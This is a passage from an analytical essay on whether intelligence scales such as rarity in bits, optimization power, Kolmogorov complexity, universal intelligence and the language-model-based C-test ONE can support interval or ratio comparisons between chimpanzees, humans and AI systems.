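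They treat the levels as a ratio scale, but the zero is less certain than the unit. The older version of their formula rates every question half a level higher. Questions at levels 2 and 4 on the new version are at 2.5 and 4.5 on the old one, so the second is 2 or 1.8 times as hard as the first, depending on the version. The lines they fitted to the rubric also have different intercepts, from −0.55 for volume to 2.55 for how unusual a task is, so level 0 in the rubric does not mark the same rarity for every kind of demand.

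### A scale that moves with the population

The spacing of the levels depends on who is alive and what they have learned. Suppose that 4 billion of the world's 8 billion people can answer an easy question, 1 billion a medium one and 125 million a hard one. Here are the three questions' levels before and after two imaginary changes.

| Population | Easy | Medium | Hard | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
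| As described | 1 bit | 3 bits | 6 bits | 2 | 3 |
| With 8 billion more babies | 2 bits | 4 bits | 7 bits | 2 | 3 |
| After schools teach the hard question to 375 million more people | 1 bit | 3 bits | 4 bits | 2 | 1 |

Including the babies shifts every question's difficulty score by the same amount, so it changes ratios such as "six times as hard" but not comparisons of gaps. The lessons change which gap is larger, even though the questions are the same.

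Romero and colleagues compare their use of the world population to choosing the average foot as a unit for measuring other objects. The comparison is only partly right. Using a different foot changes every length by the same factor, but using a different population can also change the relative spacing of points on the scale. Researchers could keep the scale stable by always using the population of a single year, but its results would still reflect what schools happened to teach before that year.

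IQ and rarity in bits are both based on the share of people who do better or worse, but they space people differently. Scores of at least 100, 130 and 160 have rarities of about 1, 5.5 and 14.9 bits, so two equal steps of 30 IQ points become steps of about 4.5 and 9.5 bits.

Suppose a mind's level is the level of the questions it answers correctly half the time. An ordinary person has about an even chance on a question that half of all people can answer, so H is about 1 bit. No level is below 0, so the lower gap is at most 1 bit. The gap claim is then true of any machine, and of many secondary-school pupils, with an even chance on questions that fewer than a quarter of people can answer.

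If H is instead the best person in the world at some kind of question, H is about 33 bits, the rarity of one person in 8 billion. With chimpanzees near 0, the machine would need about 66 bits. No question can have that level, because a question that only one person can answer is at about 33 bits, and a question that nobody can answer has p = 0 and an infinite level. On this scale, the gap claim is almost trivially true if H is an ordinary human and impossible to test if H is the best one.

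### Improbable outcomes

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) also uses the logarithm of a rarity, but the rarity is among possible outcomes instead of among people. The calculation requires an agent's ranking of the outcomes and a way to measure how many there are. It uses the share of all outcomes that the agent would rank at least as high as the one it achieved. If that share is one in 1,024, as when someone opens a lock that has 1,024 settings and only one that works, the agent has shown 10 bits of optimization power.

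This measure can exceed 33 bits because there can be far more possible outcomes than people. It also applies to chimpanzees if we know what they want. But the spacing depends on how likely each outcome would be without the agent. Suppose that a chimpanzee, a human and a machine gather 32, 48 and 60 kilograms of fruit in a place that holds 64. If every amount from 0 to 64 is equally likely, their scores are 1, 2 and 4 bits, and the upper gap is twice the lower. If instead the chance of collecting a given amount without trying falls by half with every 8 kilograms, the scores are 4, 6 and 7.5 bits, and the upper gap is smaller than the lower.

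On the LessWrong page for *Measuring Optimization Power*, a commenter argued that checkers requires no optimization power, since a program can now play it provably correctly, as mechanically as water runs downhill. Others worried about the resources used to reach an outcome. In the forum thread *how to measure optimisation power*, one participant replied that the measure already includes computing time and memory, because a system that spends all its time calculating achieves nothing. This reply covers only systems that fail, so two machines that reach the same outcome still get the same score even if one used a thousand times as much computing power.

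### The shortest program

Another way to measure difficulty without a population is to ask how long a description something needs. A few words can describe a million zeros, but a million random digits usually have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it on a universal machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. No method can calculate it for every string. Levin complexity, named after the computer scientist Leonid Levin, avoids this problem by adding the logarithm of the running time:

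Kt = the smallest value of ℓ + log₂ τ,

where ℓ is the length of a program that prints the string and τ is the number of steps it takes. A program of 20 bits that runs for 1,024 steps counts as 30.

Both measures depend on the choice of universal machine, because a task that takes a long program on one machine may be a single instruction on another. For Kolmogorov complexity, a theorem limits the difference between any two universal machines to a constant c, which is the same for every string and is roughly the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other.

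Complexity is weaker than an interval scale. Mathematicians say it is fixed up to a constant, which sounds as if only the zero can move, but the constant c is only a limit on how much two machines can differ. They may agree about one string and differ by nearly c about another, so the gaps between strings can change. For three strings with complexities C, H and S, the upper gap minus the lower is S + C − 2H, and switching machines can change this by as much as 4c. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, the upper gap must exceed the lower by more than 4,000 bits before we can be sure that it is larger on both machines.

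### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used program lengths to define intelligence itself in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They take intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The agent's score is

Υ = the sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V,

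where V is the reward that the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

This is a weighted index like the ones for calculation and language, and the universal machine sets the weights. In the earlier example, the gap claim was true only if calculation had more than 7/16 of the weight. Suppose that on one machine the program for the calculation environment takes 10 bits and the program for the language environment takes 11. Calculation then has two-thirds of the weight, and the claim is true. On a machine where the two lengths are swapped, a change of only one bit for each program, calculation has one-third of the weight and the claim is false.

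The score also has a maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's thesis, shows that the possible scores fill a closed interval. AIXI, an ideal agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score and maximises expected reward using the same weights. If humans were more than halfway from chimpanzees to AIXI on this score, no machine could satisfy the gap claim.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of machine matters much more than this, because the resulting weights can make AIXI imitate any fixed pattern of behaviour that a computer can produce. They construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the pattern but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it, and they give this environment most of the weight. If the ordinary environments together have about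 1 percent of the weight, an agent that departs from the pattern can expect at most about 1 percent of the maximum reward. AIXI therefore keeps to the pattern as long as it can expect more than that by doing so.

So for any computable behaviour, some choice of weights puts it as close as we like to the top of the scale, while an agent that is ideal under other weights can score close to the bottom. Even the order of C, H and S could then depend on the weights. Leike and Hutter also construct a machine on which all agents with a limited lifetime score the same, which makes both gaps zero. Its programs start with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, and across all these programs no action is better than any other.

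These machines are deliberately perverse. The one that makes all agents equal has no program shorter than the agent's lifetime, and Leike and Hutter call it unnatural. A defender of universal intelligence could reasonably ask for results on natural machines only, but Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Hibbard (2008) had already argued that the measure is biased without a restriction on the choice of machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, as a reason for the weights. Nobody can compute the exact score, so Legg and Veness (2011) developed an approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

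### C-test ONE

Hernández-Orallo chooses a language model as the reference machine. Such a model is trained on a great deal of human writing, so a description that is short for people usually takes few bits for the model too. In his test, C-test ONE, examinees continue sequences, each of which has a difficulty measured in bits. The name and method come from a test that he and Neus Minaya-Collado published in 1998, which used letter sequences and a very simple imaginary computer.

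A larger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes the rules for the sequences in English. The sequences then pass through several filters:

- Gemini follows each rule in two rounds of three attempts, and at least two attempts in each round must produce the same sequence.
- No rival rule of about the same cost may fit the terms shown and then continue differently. The letters a, b, b, c, c fail, because "the nth letter n times" gives c next while "one a, then every other letter twice" gives d.
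- A small reference model must be able to continue the sequence when it gets the terms shown and some description, which can be a full rule, a hint or nothing at all.

The difficulty of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest description that works, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that the reference model uses. A description's length depends on the probability the reference model gives it after reading the sequence. For example, a description with a probability of one in eight has a length of 3 bits.

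One sequence alternates between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week. It begins: 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday. Examinees see 13 terms, which include only four tastes, and must know that the fifth is umami. The main reference model was Qwen3-14B, an open model small enough to run on a modest graphics card. Without help, it went back to "sweet". The hint "basic tastes" (30.8 bits) also failed, but "5 basic tastes" (31.6 bits) worked. The model used 1,184 tokens, which adds 10.2 bits, so the difficulty is 41.8 bits. This is an upper estimate, because an untried hint with fewer bits might also have worked.

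Gemini wrote 151 sequences. Of these, 107 gave consistent results, 71 had no close rival under Qwen3-14B, and that model certified 51. Hernández-Orallo then gave the sequences to twelve language models, from two small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had three attempts to give the next five terms and had to get all five right. Across the 51 sequences, the rank correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, with a 95 percent interval from −0.87 to −0.67. The number of characters in Gemini's original rule correlated with success at −0.68.

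This is good evidence that the bits put the sequences in roughly the right order. A rank correlation can't show more than that, since it would still have been −0.79 if he had squared every difficulty.

The test can rate the difficulty of questions that no examinee has solved, which neither rarity levels nor latent-trait scores can do. The hardest certified sequence has 380 bits, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls below a third at about 190 bits, which leaves a wide range for testing stronger systems. But that range holds only ten sequences. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most of its attempts, and with so few sequences its true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 56 percent.

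### Whether the bits form a ratio scale

Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, and describes the result as bits on a ratio scale. He bases this on Levin's universal search, which tries all programs and gives more time to the short ones. The search needs at most about 2^ℓ × τ steps to find a program of length ℓ that runs for τ steps. The base-2 logarithm of this number, ℓ + log₂ τ, is the difficulty in bits, so each extra bit doubles the bound on the number of steps.

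Real models don't search this way. GPT-5.6 Sol solves about half of the sequences at a difficulty of 160 bits. Such a search would take 2^160 steps, which is more than 10^48, but the model had at most 16,000 tokens for each attempt. It presumably recognises most patterns without going through the alternatives, so an extra bit of difficulty need not double its work. Hernández-Orallo suggests comparing the measured abilities with the computing power that models use in training and in answering. This might show whether the bits track something else measurable, as temperature differences track the amount of ice that heat melts.

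In an appendix he also tests the scale directly. On a ratio scale, changing the reference model should change only the unit, so a model's abilities under two reference models should be proportional, like temperatures in kelvin and rankine. He repeated the certification with the smaller Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The twelve abilities correlated at 0.985 or more between any two reference models. Straight lines fitted to each pair missed the origin by no more than 7 bits, which is within the margin of error. He calls this only an empirical check.

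The check is less strict than it looks. Two of the twelve examinees are small models with abilities near zero under every reference model, which widens the range and helps to hold the lines near the origin. Without them the correlations are between 0.94 and 0.98, and the lines could miss the origin by more. The gaps between neighbouring examinees can also change a lot even when the correlation is high, and a claim about gaps depends on them.

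The published results allow a rough test of this. Hernández-Orallo reports the difficulties at which each model's fitted success rate passes two-thirds and one-third. The midpoint between them estimates the model's ability, because the fitted curve is symmetrical. The midpoints for GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are below, in ascending order of ability, calculated from results on small samples of sequences.

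| Reference model | Certified sequences | GPT-5 nano | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Lower gap | Upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 51 | 109.5 | 132.5 | 159.5 | 23 | 27 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 38 | 106.5 | 133.5 | 151.5 | 27 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 | 173 | 190.5 | 238.5 | 17.5 | 48 |

The upper gap is 1.2 times the lower gap with Qwen3-14B as the reference, two-thirds of the lower gap with Phi-4-reasoning, and 2.7 times the lower gap with Qwen3-8B. Changing the unit would not change these ratios.

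Chance could explain the first two rows, since a few more or fewer successes would move a model's estimated ability by several bits. GPT-5 nano also ran out of tokens on about a third of its attempts and Sonnet 5 on nearly a quarter, which lowered their scores. The last row is the least reliable, because the hardest sequence that Qwen3-8B certified has 190 bits and the curve for GPT-5.6 Sol extends far beyond that. The figures therefore don't prove that the bits have unequal intervals, but they show that we can't yet use the test to tell which of two gaps is larger, even for three models that it always ranks in the same order.

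Single sequences give clearer evidence that changing the reference model changes more than the unit. One sequence has a difficulty of 12 bits under Qwen3-14B and 103 under Phi-4-reasoning, while another has 97 under Qwen3-14B and 12 under Phi-4-reasoning, so the order of difficulty reverses. The low figures arise when a reference model continues the sequence without a hint, so that only the running time counts. A difficulty near zero therefore means that the sequence is easy for that particular reference model. A stronger model would continue more sequences without a hint, and their difficulties would fall to near zero. If it could do everything that people can, most of the difference between chimpanzees and humans would shrink to a few bits, and the gap claim would be easy to satisfy.

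### Placing a chimpanzee on these scales

Nobody has placed an animal on any of these scales, and Hernández-Orallo did not test people either, so his scale has values only for machines.

Rarity levels would be the easiest to extend to chimpanzees. Researchers would need tasks without words, success rates from a broad sample of people, and the same amount of practice for both species. Choosing the cup that hides food would have a level close to 0, since nearly everyone past infancy can do it. If one untrained person in a thousand could match Ayumu's accuracy on the numeral task at the shortest exposure, his level would be about 10 bits, far above an ordinary person's 1. A chimpanzee would have a different level for each task, and combining them would again require weights.

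Comparing chimpanzees, people and machines by optimization power would require an outcome that all of them want, or at least pursue, and an agreed estimate of how often that outcome would happen without them. The outcome could be food for the animals and points for the machines. The estimate is harder to agree on, and the fruit example shows that the choice of estimate can determine which gap is larger.

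To give C-test ONE to an animal, researchers could replace words with pictures or tones and let the animal choose the next one. They would have to teach it to continue sequences, then test it on new ones so that it could not succeed by repeating what earned food before. They would also need a reference model that can read pictures or sounds. The sequences that a chimpanzee could continue are probably simple repetitions, which a model like Qwen3-14B continues without a hint in about 8 to 13 bits. These sequences would all be close together at the bottom of the scale, and their order would depend mostly on how many tokens the reference model happened to use.

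A weaker reference model would spread out the easy sequences, as Hernández-Orallo found with Qwen3-8B, but it can't certify the hard ones needed to test a superintelligence. Covering the whole range would take at least two reference models and a rate for converting bits between them. His fits put the rate between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B at about 1.46. Dividing by that rate converts the table's Qwen3-8B gaps of 17.5 and 48 bits to 12 and 33, but the gaps under Qwen3-14B are 23 and 27.
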